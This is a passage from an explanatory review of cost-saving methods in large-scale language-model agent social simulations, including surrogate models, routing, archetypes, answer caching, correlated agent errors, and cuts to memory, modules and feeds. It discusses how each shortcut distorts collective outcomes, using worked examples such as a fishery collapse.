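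A surrogate is limited to situations like those in its training data. Guan and colleagues found that opinions about short videos developed differently when agents communicated in Chinese and in French. A surrogate trained on conversations in one language cannot predict that difference. It also could not respond to a news report about mass layoffs that arrived halfway through the run. Light Society's design allows periodic retraining on data from the running simulation, but this requires new answers from the larger model, and someone has to notice that the old answers no longer apply.

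Guan and colleagues also ran a much smaller experiment in which a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, updated every opinion. Its 1,000 agents varied in confidence and reflected each evening on what they had heard. After 20 simulated days, 33% were supporters on a sparse artificial network like the one in the billion-agent run, compared with 5% on a network of real friendships from the streaming site Twitch. The number of links explains part of that gap, since an artificial network about as dense as the Twitch one had 16% supporters. Even so, simulating a billion agents instead of 1,000 would not make up for an unrealistic network structure.

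### Sending some decisions to a better model

Instead of choosing one model for everything, a program can route each decision to a suitable one. In Light Society this works in four steps:

1. An event, such as a message from another agent, creates a request for a decision.
2. The program checks whether it can reuse the answer to a similar earlier request.
3. If not, it sends the request to a full language model, a distilled surrogate or another provider, depending on how faithful the answer needs to be and what computing capacity is free.
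4. The answer becomes a new event, which updates the agents and their world.

The opinion experiments used a simpler form of routing, with a preset share of interactions for each model. The shares ranged from 0 to 100% in the 10,000-agent test, and a million-agent run used an even split. Preset shares are useful for testing a surrogate, but they send easy decisions to the expensive model as often as hard ones.

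The program could use the surrogate's own probabilities to decide which decisions to send to the language model. For example, it could accept the surrogate's answer when "neutral" gets 95%, but call the language model when "neutral" gets 40% and "agree" gets 35%. Sending 10% of the interactions in the billion-agent run to the language model would have meant up to 300 million calls, or about $20,000 on GPT-6 Luna at the prompt length assumed earlier. But a surrogate can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, especially when the input is unlike its training data. Also sending the language model a small random sample of the "easy" decisions would help reveal such errors.

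Routing by available capacity carries a different risk, because when many agents act at once, the better model is busy and more decisions go to the cheaper one. Decisions would then be crudest during the most eventful moments of the simulation, such as a panic or a viral rumour. If agents were also more excitable when run on the cheaper model, a panic would increase activity and send more decisions to that model, which would intensify the panic.

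Routing by importance usually means giving core agents a better model, which can be very cheap. In OASIS's million-agent run, core agents accounted for only 0.2% of activations. At one call per activation and AgentSociety's prompt length, running every agent on GPT-6 Luna would cost about $40. Moving only the core agents to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 100 times as much per token, would add about $8, not counting any reasoning tokens. Running every agent on Astra would cost almost $4,000.

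If core and ordinary agents use different models, any difference in their behaviour may come from the models. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, agents on Gemini 1.5 Flash withstood much more peer pressure than those on GPT-4o-mini. If core agents ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash and ordinary agents on GPT-4o-mini, the core agents would appear stubborn and the ordinary agents easily led, even if their profiles were identical. A short run with the models swapped would show whether the ordinary agents then become the stubborn ones.

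### Equations for ordinary agents

The most drastic shortcut is to run ordinary agents without language models or neural networks. Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) did this with HiSim, a simulator of social movements on X introduced in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*. A language model drives the core users, and the many ordinary users follow traditional agent-based models. Yang and colleagues list HiSim with 300 and 700 agents, so its published tests were far smaller than the populations for which the method would be most useful.

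A typical equation for ordinary agents is the bounded confidence model, which Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000. Each agent's opinion is a number, here between 0 and 1, and agents listen only to opinions close to their own:

new opinion = old opinion + μ × (other opinion − old opinion), if the two opinions differ by less than ε

Here μ is the fraction of the gap between two opinions that the agent moves, and ε is the largest gap at which it still moves. With μ at 0.5 and ε at 0.2, an agent at 0.4 that encounters an opinion of 0.5 moves to 0.45. It ignores an opinion of 0.9.

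Rules like this are a reasonable choice because most users do little on a social network besides read and occasionally pass something on. In the earlier cascade calculation, the outcome depended on a 5% chance of reposting, which a random number generator can reproduce as well as a language model can. Researchers can fit a rule to real data and inspect it, and each decision costs almost nothing. Rules can also be more accurate. Act2Loc reproduced people's range of movement far better than a language model that had no map data, and on Miao and colleagues' email records, a purely statistical process matched the number of contacts better than language-model agents did.

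The main objection to using rules is that they fix in advance what many researchers want to find out. The bounded confidence model works on numbers, so the program has to convert a core agent's post into a score before ordinary agents can respond. Two posts with the same score then have the same effect, even if one contains a persuasive argument and the other an insult. Giving agents a 5% chance of reposting a message has the same problem, because someone has to know beforehand that 5% is right for that particular message.

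The equation can also determine the collective outcome by itself. If opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, the bounded confidence model typically ends in consensus when ε is 0.5 and in two opposing camps when ε is 0.2. Even if every core agent runs on the most capable language model available, the simulation could still polarise mainly because of the value the researcher chose for ε.

Ordinary agents also carry most cascades, because a message that spreads from person to person has to pass through them. If the core agents are fixed at the start, a hybrid simulation can't show a post by someone with few followers suddenly reaching millions, as sometimes happens on social media, because its ordinary agents don't write their own posts.

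Which argument is stronger depends on the research question. If researchers know how people respond to a message and want to learn how far it travels through different networks, a fitted rule is enough and a language model may only add noise. If they want to know which of two messages people will pass on, the ordinary agents need language models to read the messages.

The work can also be divided within each agent instead of between agents. *SenseWalk* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates visitors to places such as museums and exhibitions. A language model handles each visitor's goals and interests, while equations handle the walking and keep visitors from colliding with walls or each other. So every visitor still uses a language model for decisions that depend on meaning.

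When a hybrid simulation runs its ordinary agents on rules, a builder can check that choice with Light Society's substitution test. The builder lets the language model decide for a random 25% of the ordinary agents, then for 50%, and sees whether the collective outcome changes. If it changes steadily as the share rises, the rule is affecting the result, and adding more agents that follow the same rule won't fix that.

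## What changes when many agents share one answer?

Developers can base every decision on the full language model and still save money by letting many agents share its answers. The agents can all copy one answer, or they can share a probability and each draw their own decision from it. Copying, however, makes whole groups act in unison, which can change what happens to the society.

### Archetypes in AgentTorch

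Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, used archetypes to simulate all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their simulator, AgentTorch, combines a model of the disease with a model of the labour market. The agents decide whether to isolate at home and whether to work, as follows:

1. The program groups agents by the characteristics that appear in the prompt, such as age, gender, income band and area. Agents with the same combination form one archetype.
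2. It writes a prompt for each archetype that also gives the number of new cases, the length of the pandemic so far and any stimulus payment. The prompt asks for a yes or a no.
3. It sends the prompt to the model M times. The share of "yes" answers becomes the archetype's probability.
4. Each agent makes its own random draw with that probability. If two of three answers were "yes", every member has a two-thirds chance of going to work.

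The number of calls no longer depends on the number of agents:

model calls per step = archetypes × actions × M

With M set to 3, one weekly work decision for the whole city took 400 model calls, or one for every 21,000 agents. If the 400 include all three calls for each archetype, there were about 133 archetypes, averaging 63,000 agents each.

The case numbers in the prompt come from the simulation, so agents can respond to an outbreak that their own behaviour caused. When Chopra and colleagues told the model that the pandemic had lasted 30 weeks longer than it had, the agents became less willing to isolate, and infections rose.

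### What AgentTorch's tests show

Chopra and colleagues compared the agents' work decisions with official labour statistics for December 2020 to March 2021. The match improved as they added information about the disease and stimulus payments to the prompt. Simulated and real changes over time were positively correlated in three of the city's five boroughs, an encouraging but modest result.

The researchers then compared archetypes with two other designs, one in which agents followed fixed equations and one in which each agent had its own model calls. They fitted each design to past data and used it to forecast infections for 16 weeks and unemployment for 80. The table shows the mean squared errors.

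| Design | Agents | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed equations | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| Own calls for each agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Agents with their own model calls did worst, but there were only 300 of them because the researchers allowed 300 calls per step. Each agent represented 28,000 New Yorkers, and in a population that small, a disease can die out by chance. The comparison therefore suggests that 300 calls are better used on archetypes than on separate agents, at least for an epidemic. It doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by sharing answers, which would require a run of the same size as the archetype run in which every agent had its own calls.

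### Copying a cached answer

Light Society can share answers through a prompt cache, which stores earlier prompts with the model's answers. Guan and colleagues describe an exact cache, which reuses an answer only when the new prompt is identical to an old one, and a semantic cache, which reuses an answer when the two prompts are close enough in meaning.

Unlike a prefix cache, which only saves processing, a prompt cache replaces the model's answer, so it can change behaviour.

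A prompt cache stores one sampled answer, which every agent with the same prompt then reuses. An archetype stores the probability of each answer, and each agent draws from it separately. Suppose 1,000 agents have identical prompts and the model answers "yes" 30% of the time. With a well-estimated archetype, about 300 agents say yes. With a cache, there is a 30% chance that all 1,000 say yes and a 70% chance that none do.

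An exact cache makes no difference if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Builders can come close to this by setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. But then all 1,000 agents say no, and the less common answer disappears, as it does in Light Society's lookup table.

Semantic caches can also match prompts that look alike but differ in meaning. Guan and colleagues ran their simulation with a claim about AI and mass unemployment and with its negation. The two statements differ by one word, so a cache with a loose similarity threshold might treat them as the same question and return "agree" for both.

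A cache can keep agents from all giving the same answer by storing several answers to each prompt and picking one at random for each agent, which makes it work much like an archetype. It should replace old answers from time to time, because otherwise a set that is unrepresentative by chance can affect the whole run. Rerunning the simulation with the same stored answers won't reveal this problem. In Light Society's billion-agent simulation, for instance, the shares of opinions varied by less than 0.01% across five runs, but all five used the same surrogate.

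### How sharing changes the variance

Suppose that N agents fall into K equal groups, and each agent takes some action with probability p. The fraction of the population that takes the action averages p whether or not agents share answers, but sharing changes how much that fraction varies from round to round.

- **One call per agent.** A single yes-or-no decision has variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent decisions has variance p(1 − p)/N.
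- **One copied answer per group.** There are only K independent decisions, however many agents copy them, so the variance is p(1 − p)/K.
- **M answers per group, then a draw for each agent.** The estimated probabilities rest on K × M answers and contribute p(1 − p)/(KM). The agents' own draws add almost p(1 − p)/N. The total is about p(1 − p)/(KM) + p(1 − p)/N.

The exact formula multiplies the last term by (1 − 1/M). With a single answer per group, the estimated probability is always 0 or 1, so the agents' draws add no variation and the total is again p(1 − p)/K.

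Adding agents reduces only the noise that depends on the number of agents. AgentTorch uses 400 model calls to decide for 8.4 million agents. If the groups that share an answer are equal in size, the share of people at work can have a standard deviation of up to 2.5 percentage points, the same maximum as in a poll of 400 people. If every agent decided independently, it would be at most 0.02 points.

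With only three answers, every member of an archetype can also still end up doing the same thing. If the true probability of an action is 30%, all three answers agree 37% of the time. Chopra and colleagues tested M at 1, 3 and 6 and found that results with GPT-3.5 improved considerably at higher values. They suggest that repeated calls mitigate biased answers, but the calls more likely reduce noise, because repetition can't correct a model that leans the same way every time.

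### A fishery that collapses too often

Suppose 1,000 agents share a fishery. In each round, every agent has a 30% chance of overharvesting, and the fish stock collapses if more than 35% of agents overharvest. The table compares ways of simulating one round. In every row except the first, the agents form ten equal groups.

| Method | Model calls | Standard deviation of the share | Chance of collapse |
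|---|---|---|---|
| One call per agent | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |
| One copied answer per group | 10 | 14.5 points | 35% |
| 3 answers per group, then draws | 30 | 8.4 points | 27% |
| 10 answers per group, then draws | 100 | 4.8 points | 15% |
| 100 answers per group, then draws | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 0.7% |

The fishery collapses when at least 351 agents overharvest in a round, and the average is 300. If agents decide independently, a collapse happens about once in 3,400 rounds. If each answer is copied to 100 agents, four "yes" answers out of ten are enough to cause a collapse, and the fishery lasts about three rounds on average.

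Overharvesting averages 30% in both cases, so the average alone wouldn't reveal the difference. A researcher who looked at the collapses might conclude that the agents can't manage a common resource, although their individual tendencies are exactly the same.

Copying answers can also make collapse look less likely than it is. If each agent has a 40% chance of overharvesting, agents that decide independently destroy the fishery in about 99.9% of rounds. Agents split into ten groups that each share one answer destroy it in only 62% of rounds, because in the rest three or fewer groups overharvest, which is too few to destroy it.

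If the cached answers stay the same throughout each run, about 35% of runs collapse in the first round and the rest never do. A researcher might look for a social difference between the two sets of runs, but they differ only in ten random draws.

Archetypes reduce the problem, but with few calls they don't remove it. Even with 100 answers per group, which takes as many calls as asking for every agent separately, a collapse is about 25 times as likely as with independent decisions. The extra risk arises because noise in the estimated probabilities adds to the noise in the agents' own draws. So archetypes make sense only when there are far more agents than calls, and a study of rare events needs enough calls to keep the noise in the estimated probabilities small.

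### What accurate probabilities still leave out

Even with perfectly estimated probabilities, grouping can remove the differences between people that matter most for a collective outcome.

AgentTorch's agents draw a new decision at each step, regardless of their earlier ones. Suppose each member of an archetype has a 50% chance of isolating each week. After ten weeks, only about 0.1% of them will have isolated the whole time. If people instead stuck to their habits, half would have isolated every week and the other half never. Weekly isolation would be 50% in both cases, but a disease could reach nearly everyone if decisions were redrawn each week and only half the people if habits persisted.

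A builder can make agents more consistent without extra model calls by giving each one a fixed random number between 0 and 1. An agent with the number 0.2 then isolates whenever its archetype's probability is above 0.2. This preserves the population's average, but losing a job or being ill last month still can't make an individual agent more careful, because the model's input doesn't include those events.

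The disease in AgentTorch spreads through households, workplaces and other contacts, but the prompt describes that spread only by the number of cases in the neighbourhood. Two women of the same age, income and area therefore have the same chance of isolating, even if one has a sick husband at home. Adding whether someone at home is ill would double the number of archetypes. Ten such yes-or-no facts would turn 133 archetypes into about 136,000, and generating three answers for each would take over 400,000 model calls per decision.

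Copying answers also correlates the wrong agents. Strangers make the same choice because they share an age and income, while a couple at the same address decide separately because they belong to different archetypes. In reality, people who live together are more likely to influence each other than strangers are.

**Rare individuals.** Suppose 1% of people would organise a protest. With three answers per archetype, 97% of archetypes get no "yes" and so contain no organisers. In nearly all the others, one answer in three is "yes", so a third of the members become organisers. An archetype of 63,000 people would then have 21,000 organisers instead of 630. The average across the city is still about 1%, but a protest that needs a few organisers in every neighbourhood would develop quite differently.

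Finer groups can recover some of this variety. *GA-S³* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used one agent to represent each group of people and predicted a week of online traffic for 30 news events. The average error fell from 69% to 34% and then 16% as it divided the population into smaller groups. For education news, it represented about 61 million students and teachers with 2 groups, then 5, then 16. An older method with 1,000 individual agents also had an error of 69%.

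Those results concern traffic volume, which depends largely on how many people each group represents. Zhang, Song and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no explicit network and no interaction between individuals. It might predict how many people view a story, but it can't show how one person persuaded another to share it.

### Comparing shared answers with a full run

*APS* provides the comparison missing from AgentTorch's tests. It simulates how 10,000 agents respond to news of a chemical attack on a subway over eight rounds. Each agent's prompt includes its own last decision and a summary of its neighbours' decisions. The researchers compared a full run, which needs 80,000 calls, with several methods that used 15,500.

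The table gives results for the final round. A distance of 0 would mean that each of the five possible answers was as common in one run as in the other.

| Method | Distance from the full run | Agents with the same answer as in the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Each cluster shares an answer | 0.167 | 32% |
| Each group shares a distribution of answers | 0.016 | 54% |
| APS | 0.011 | 62% |

For the same number of calls, sharing a distribution of answers gave results about ten times closer to the full run than sharing a single answer. The model's answers were deterministic, so the improvement must come from capturing differences between group members rather than from sampling the same prompt repeatedly.

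The last column shows why an accurate population average is not enough. Even with the best method, 38% of agents ended up with a different answer from the one they had in the full run. This may be harmless in an opinion poll, but it matters if the next round depends on what particular neighbours think.

APS gets its results by adding two safeguards to shared answers. One is to ask the model separately about agents with unusual profiles, instead of giving them answers from more typical agents. With the number of calls held constant, this cut the distance from 0.022 to 0.011, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. This safeguard would miss a rare opinion held by an agent with an ordinary profile.

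APS also checks a random sample of the agents that received shared answers, and uses the errors to correct the population totals. In a separate test with equal numbers of calls, this correction reduced the distance from 0.075 to 0.019. But the program doesn't change the agents' states to match the corrected totals, so a mistaken answer can still influence neighbours in the next round, even when the published percentages are accurate.

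Results from the final round may also look too favourable. In a check of the whole 10,000-agent run, the distance peaked at 0.094 before falling to 0.015 at the end, and the peak matters when studying how a panic develops.

With 10 million agents, APS cut the number of calls from 80 million to about 210,000, a factor of 381. The run was only about 8.5 times as fast, taking 27 hours instead of 9.6 days, because grouping the agents and processing their data took most of the time. The APS run's final distance from the full run was 0.094.

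### When AI agents really would act together

In the fishery example, decisions should be independent, so giving many agents the same answer is an error. In a study of AI agents, shared answers can be correct and independent decisions the error, because thousands of real agents may run on the same model and receive the same news.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten agents based on Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Each agent made its own model calls, but the errors of any two agents had an average correlation of 0.70. The researchers converted this into an effective number of independent agents:

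effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

By this formula, a group of 10 agents and a group of 1,000 are each equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. In tests with 5 to 40 agents, the equivalent number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

The same formula applies to the fishery. When ten groups copy their answers, the average correlation between two agents is about 0.1, and the effective number is ten. If the harvesters were AI agents with a correlation of 0.70, the share that overharvests would have a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points. Even the version with copied answers would then make the agents too independent. (The 0.70 comes from questions about common misconceptions, so the correlation for harvesting decisions could be quite different.)

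Agents can be this correlated without copying each other because the probability changes with the situation. Suppose a new report on fish stocks arrives every round. In a third of rounds, the report pushes the model towards fishing more, and each agent has a 90% chance of overharvesting. In the other rounds, the chance is close to zero. The average chance is still 30%, but the fishery collapses in a third of rounds, even if every agent gets a separate model call.

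An archetype would reproduce those collapses if the program called the model again with each new report. If the program used a stored average of 30%, collapse would seem to be a one-in-3,400 event, but the independence behind that figure would be an artefact of using the stored average.

The correlation is likely to be high when agents have the same model, similar instructions and the same information. Begin and colleagues found that it also depends on the settings:

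- At a temperature of 0.3, the correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.54 at 1.0.
- Giving agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44.
- Between agents on different models, it averaged 0.40, compared with 0.68 between agents on the same model.
- Training on preferences between answers, a common step in making chat models, raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model with 8 billion parameters.

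To predict how a company's AI agents would behave, a simulation builder should copy the temperature and instructions the company uses. Random personas or a higher temperature might make the simulated population look more human, but they would hide the risk that the real agents all act at once.

Using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independent answers either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models and, according to Begin and colleagues, finds that correlated errors are widespread and increase with capability.

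How much correlation researchers find also depends on how they define independence. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that estimated excess agreement can almost disappear under a different baseline for independence. For example, if some questions are hard for every model, a researcher can attribute the shared errors to similarity between the models or to the difficulty of the questions.

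That distinction matters for explaining why agents agree, but the fishery collapses in either case. To predict a collapse, a builder needs to know how often the agents make the same choice in the situations they will face. The builder can measure this before a large run by putting the same decision to a few dozen agents in many situations and recording how much the share that says yes varies from one situation to the next.

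## What is lost when each agent thinks, sees and remembers less?

A builder can give every agent its own model calls and still save money by simplifying each agent. The agent can have fewer modules, a shorter memory or a narrower view of what others do, or its world can run on ordinary code instead of a language model's descriptions. Some of these cuts remove the information that links one agent's behaviour to another's, which changes how the society behaves even if each agent still looks sensible on its own.

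### Agents that don't keep track of each other

*Project Sid* reran its Minecraft villages with parts of the agents switched off. In one experiment, 30 agents with the same personality started in the same village with the same goal, to survive together and make the village efficient. Over 20 minutes, each agent set or renewed a subgoal every 5 to 10 seconds. The prompt for this step listed the agent's traits, its current subgoal and what other agents were doing. Afterwards, GPT-4o read each agent's subgoals five at a time and inferred a role from them, such as farmer or guard.

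Complete agents took up a variety of roles and mostly kept them. The team then removed the social awareness module, which agents use to profile each other's goals and intentions. Across three simulations, the agents without it kept changing roles, and their roles were much more alike.

An agent that knows ten others are farming has a reason to go mining instead. If all 30 agents know only that the village needs food, farming looks sensible to each of them, because they share a personality, a goal and a language model.

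The result shows that agents need information about each other, but a language model may not have to produce it. Ordinary code could count the roles and add a line such as "12 farmers, 3 miners, no guards" to each prompt. That would take far less computation, but every agent would see exact counts for the whole society, and all the farmers might become guards at once.

The agents' instructions and skills also account for some of the pattern. The prompt requires agents to keep their subgoal unless they have achieved it, which makes roles last longer, and bars them from becoming builders. *Project Sid* notes elsewhere that the agents lack the vision and spatial reasoning to put up buildings together.

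In a larger test, 50 agents with different personalities lived together for four hours. The researchers compared how likeable each agent's personality was with how the others felt about that agent, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The figures below cover only agents that at least five others had an opinion about.

| | With social modules | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between likeability and others' feelings | 0.81 | 0.62 |
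| Rise in others' feelings per point of likeability | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Predicted feelings towards an agent with likeability 9 | 7.7 | 5.7 |

The simpler agents could still tell roughly who was likeable, but they reacted less than half as strongly. If a researcher counted only ratings above 7 as friendships, the simpler agents might appear to have almost none. A measure based on rank would show a much smaller difference between the two societies.

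### Taxes that rise either way

*Project Sid*'s tax experiment tests whether a few agents can change a law and, through it, everyone's behaviour. It has 25 ordinary citizens, three influencers and an election manager who lives far away. Under the law, citizens must put 20% of their belongings into a community chest, and they can pay during five tax seasons in the first ten minutes. Meanwhile, the influencers argue for higher or lower taxes, the citizens comment on the law, the manager turns their comments into amendments, and everyone votes. Five more tax seasons follow under the new law.

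The team ran each of the following combinations four times.

| Version | Anti-tax influencers | Pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full agents | Payments fall | Payments rise |
| Full agents, but the law cannot change | No change | No change |
| Reduced agents | Payments rise | Payments rise |

In one run with full agents and anti-tax influencers, the new law set the tax rate at 5 to 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. The second row suggests that influencers affected payments mainly by influencing the law, because payments stayed the same when the law was unchanged.

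The reduced agents kept only their memory, their skills and the controller. They still voted and paid taxes, but their payments rose whether influencers supported or opposed taxes. If the researchers had tested only pro-tax influencers, payments would have risen with both the full and the reduced agents, and the reduced agents would have seemed good enough. Anyone testing a simplified agent should therefore try opposing influences on the society.

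The comparison doesn't show which module mattered, because the team removed several at once. The payments also don't show whether the reduced agents voted for higher taxes or paid more than they owed. Four runs are enough to notice such a clear difference in direction, but they give only a rough idea of its size.

Some builders add components to their agents instead. In *CitySim*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) gave agents beliefs, long-term goals and a memory for places, and simulated tens of thousands of them. They report a closer match to human behaviour than earlier systems achieved. This result supports richer agents in general, but a builder with limited resources needs to know which additions produced the gain.

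### Less memory, more cooperation

Memory is an obvious thing to cut because it can take up a growing part of every prompt. Few experiments vary the length of agents' memory and measure the effect on the group, and they are small. The two with the most detailed results used 100 and 16 agents.

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, put 100 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a flat surface where distance represents how close a relationship is. At each of 500 steps, the agents could move and played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone in range. Each agent's prompt always included its neighbours' current choices, and the researchers varied how many past encounters with each neighbour it also included.

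| Encounters remembered per neighbour | Cooperation, agents with personalities | Neighbours per agent, with personalities | Cooperation, no personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 | 51% |

Without memory, agents with personalities gathered in large, stable, cooperative clusters. With one remembered encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing. With three, the agents scattered and nearly all defected.

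One cause may be that the program flips each agent's choice at random 3% of the time. For an agent with 17.6 neighbours, the chance that at least one neighbour flips in a given step is about 41%. An agent without memory has no record of the defection once that neighbour cooperates again, while an agent with memory sees it in its next prompt. Hishiki and colleagues also had a small model score the tone of the agents' remarks about the past, from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.60 without memory to −0.24 with memory of three encounters. A similar decline appeared in the first 30 steps, so the remarks were not just a response to a society that had already collapsed.

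Removing the history may not have made the prompts shorter. Agents without memory had an average of about 17.6 neighbours to read about at each step. Agents that remembered three encounters with each neighbour had about 2.5 neighbours and seven or eight past encounters to read about. A cut that seems to reduce the computation for one agent can therefore increase it once the society's behaviour changes in response.

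The last column of the table shows what happened when Hishiki and colleagues removed the agents' personalities, which are five numbers in the prompt for traits such as agreeableness. With three remembered encounters, cooperation was 51% without personalities and 8% with them, though the version without them had three runs per setting instead of ten. The researchers suggest that when agents have personalities, a few suspicious ones start the distrust that memory then spreads. The effect of a shorter memory therefore depends on what else the builder has removed.

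*The Memory Curse* (2026), however, reports that agents without any history hardly cooperated at all in a public goods game and a trust game. With most models, a short history sharply increased cooperation and a longer one reduced it again, while some models stayed cooperative throughout. Agents without memory may have cooperated so much in Hishiki and colleagues' experiment because they could still see what their neighbours were doing and walk away.

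### The same cut in two kinds of network

Memory also affects whether a group can agree. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 agents choose among ten letters. In each round, a random pair of neighbours picked one letter each, and both scored points if the letters matched. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Every agent had three neighbours. Some networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents, and others were centralised, with tighter clusters and longer paths.

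| Network | Encounters remembered | Rounds until the number of letters settled | Matches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory made centralised networks settle almost five times as fast, because each cluster had fixed on its own letter, but it slowed settling in the other kind of network. In both kinds, it left more rival letters in use.

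This is partly because the agents mostly chose the letter that their partners had used most often within their memory. An agent that remembers ten encounters in which partners chose M needs six encounters with P before P is in the majority, while an agent with a memory of two needs only two. Short memories let a common letter spread despite old habits in a decentralised network, but in a clustered one they may leave agents between clusters switching back and forth.

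A pilot run on one network therefore can't show that a shorter memory is harmless on another. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also didn't test agents with no memory, which is where Hishiki and colleagues found the biggest change.

### Summaries instead of records

Builders can compress old memories instead of deleting them. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares two memory designs in a simulated echo chamber. In one, agents summarise recent events, consolidate the summaries into long-term memory and update an explicit belief. In the other, they only observe, remember and act.

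The simpler design reduced final polarisation by about 12%, from 2.990 to 2.641, but it cut an index of how far agents sort into like-minded neighbourhoods from 0.411 to 0.193. The simpler agents might therefore be acceptable in a study of overall polarisation, but a study of echo chambers would miss more than half of the effect. The paper suggests that consolidation amplifies the pattern by turning repeated exposure to similar posts into one coherent view, so summarising memories to save text can also make agents more extreme.

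The content of an agent's memory matters too. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of online opinion, that longer memories tend to reduce runaway polarisation because people who remember what they said before stay closer to it. But remembering other people's betrayals can reduce trust. So if a prompt has room for only five memories, it may matter less how many there are than whether they record the agent's own statements or its neighbours' betrayals.

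People who reuse a simulator can easily overlook these settings. *Shachi* (2025) reran OASIS with 111 agents and a chat history of five entries. If such a rerun gives a different result, the cause could be the memory setting as easily as the smaller population.

### What the feed lets through

In a large society, no agent can read everything. OASIS's million-agent run produced 733,824 posts. Assuming 50 tokens per post, an agent that read them all before making one decision would use about 37 million input tokens, which would cost about $3.70 on GPT-6 Luna.

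A feed keeps the amount each agent reads fixed. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, a recommendation system ranks the posts and stores the highest-ranked ones for each agent, and an active agent sees a random sample of those. In the Reddit test with 10,000 agents, the system stored 5,000 posts for each agent, and each active agent read five. Reading all 21,919 posts would have meant over 4,000 times as much text.

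The feed also determines how many agents read each post. In that test, about 1,000 active agents read five posts each per step, which makes 5,000 readings for 5,000 stored posts. With 100 agents, about 10 were active and the store held 50 posts, so there were 50 readings for 50 posts. Each stored post therefore got about one reading per step at either size. Yang and colleagues found clearer herd behaviour in the larger population, but the individual posts did not have larger crowds around them. (This also makes longer comment threads an unlikely reason for the slow steps in the largest run.)

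On the simulated X, the feed decides who can influence whom. One of the three numbers in a post's score depends on the author's followers:

follower factor = the larger of 1 and log₁₀₀₀(followers + 1)

Every author with fewer than 1,000 followers has a factor of 1. The factor is 1.49 for an author with 30,000 followers and 2 for one with a million. If an ordinary agent's post has an interest match of 0.60, it scores 0.60. A post of the same age by an agent with 30,000 followers scores 0.61 with a match of only 0.41. If the store has room for just one of them, it keeps the second, and the ordinary agent's post has no chance of being read.

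Yang and colleagues removed the feed and reran 28 of their real cascades. Posts could then travel only along existing links, and most of the groups had too few of them. In most cases the message stopped spreading early, typically after one popular account had broadcast it to its followers. Some entertainment topics still spread well because enough fans followed each other to pass the news along.

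The test shows how much the cascades depended on the feed, but not that this feed is right. People also find posts through searches, group chats and news sites, and the simulated feed may be making up for all of these. Even the choice of model for comparing texts made a difference. The simulation reproduced the cascades much better with two versions of BERT, a small language model that turns text into numbers, than with MiniLM. One of the two had been trained on billions of tweets and could connect a user's interest in Barry Allen with a post about the Flash, the superhero he becomes. Such a model uses little compute compared with the agents' own calls, so it makes little sense to choose a worse one to save compute.

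Even with the feed, the simulated cascades had too few links from the first post to the last. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the simple recommendation system and to profiles that gave little detail about the ordinary users in the middle of a chain. A researcher could therefore get the number of people reached roughly right but misjudge how much a message's spread depends on those people passing it on to each other.

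*GraphWake* (2026) tests exposure more directly, using a method that polarises a community by targeting a few of its agents. In the main test, the 90% of agents that were not targeted also became more polarised. When the researchers hid the targets' posts from the other agents, polarisation stayed close to its normal level. Polarisation was also more closely tied to how far the posts reached than to whether the method targeted 5% or 20% of the agents. A builder who shortens the list of visible posts to save tokens also changes that reach.

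### A coded city or a narrated one

The world around the agents also needs rules. Ordinary code can track where each agent is and how long a journey takes, or a language model can make up these details as the simulation runs.

In Zhang and colleagues' test on Beijing residents, the coded city came far closer to people's real range of movement than the model-narrated one (an error of 0.023 against 0.427). The narrated version used three prompts for each trip:

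1. The first turned the agent's intention into a type of place, such as a grocery store.
2. The second received the agent's location and that type of place, and returned a name and a distance.
3. The third estimated the travel time from the distance, the weather and the agent's profile.

The second prompt contains no map, so the model has to invent the shop and its distance. The prompt's format example is a supermarket 1,500 metres away, which may pull the answers towards that figure. Because the model answers separately for each trip, two neighbours could go to the same shop and travel different distances. That would matter more in a study of epidemics or rumours, which depend on people being in the same place.

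Simulating the city in code also takes less computing time than having a language model do it. In the run with 30,000 agents, the agents made about 227,000 requests to the simulated city per round. If a language model had answered those too, at the GPUs' rate of about 120 calls per second, each round would have taken another 32 minutes. Using the model to narrate only journeys would add far fewer calls. At four trips a day and three prompts per trip, each agent would need 12 calls on top of its usual 287.

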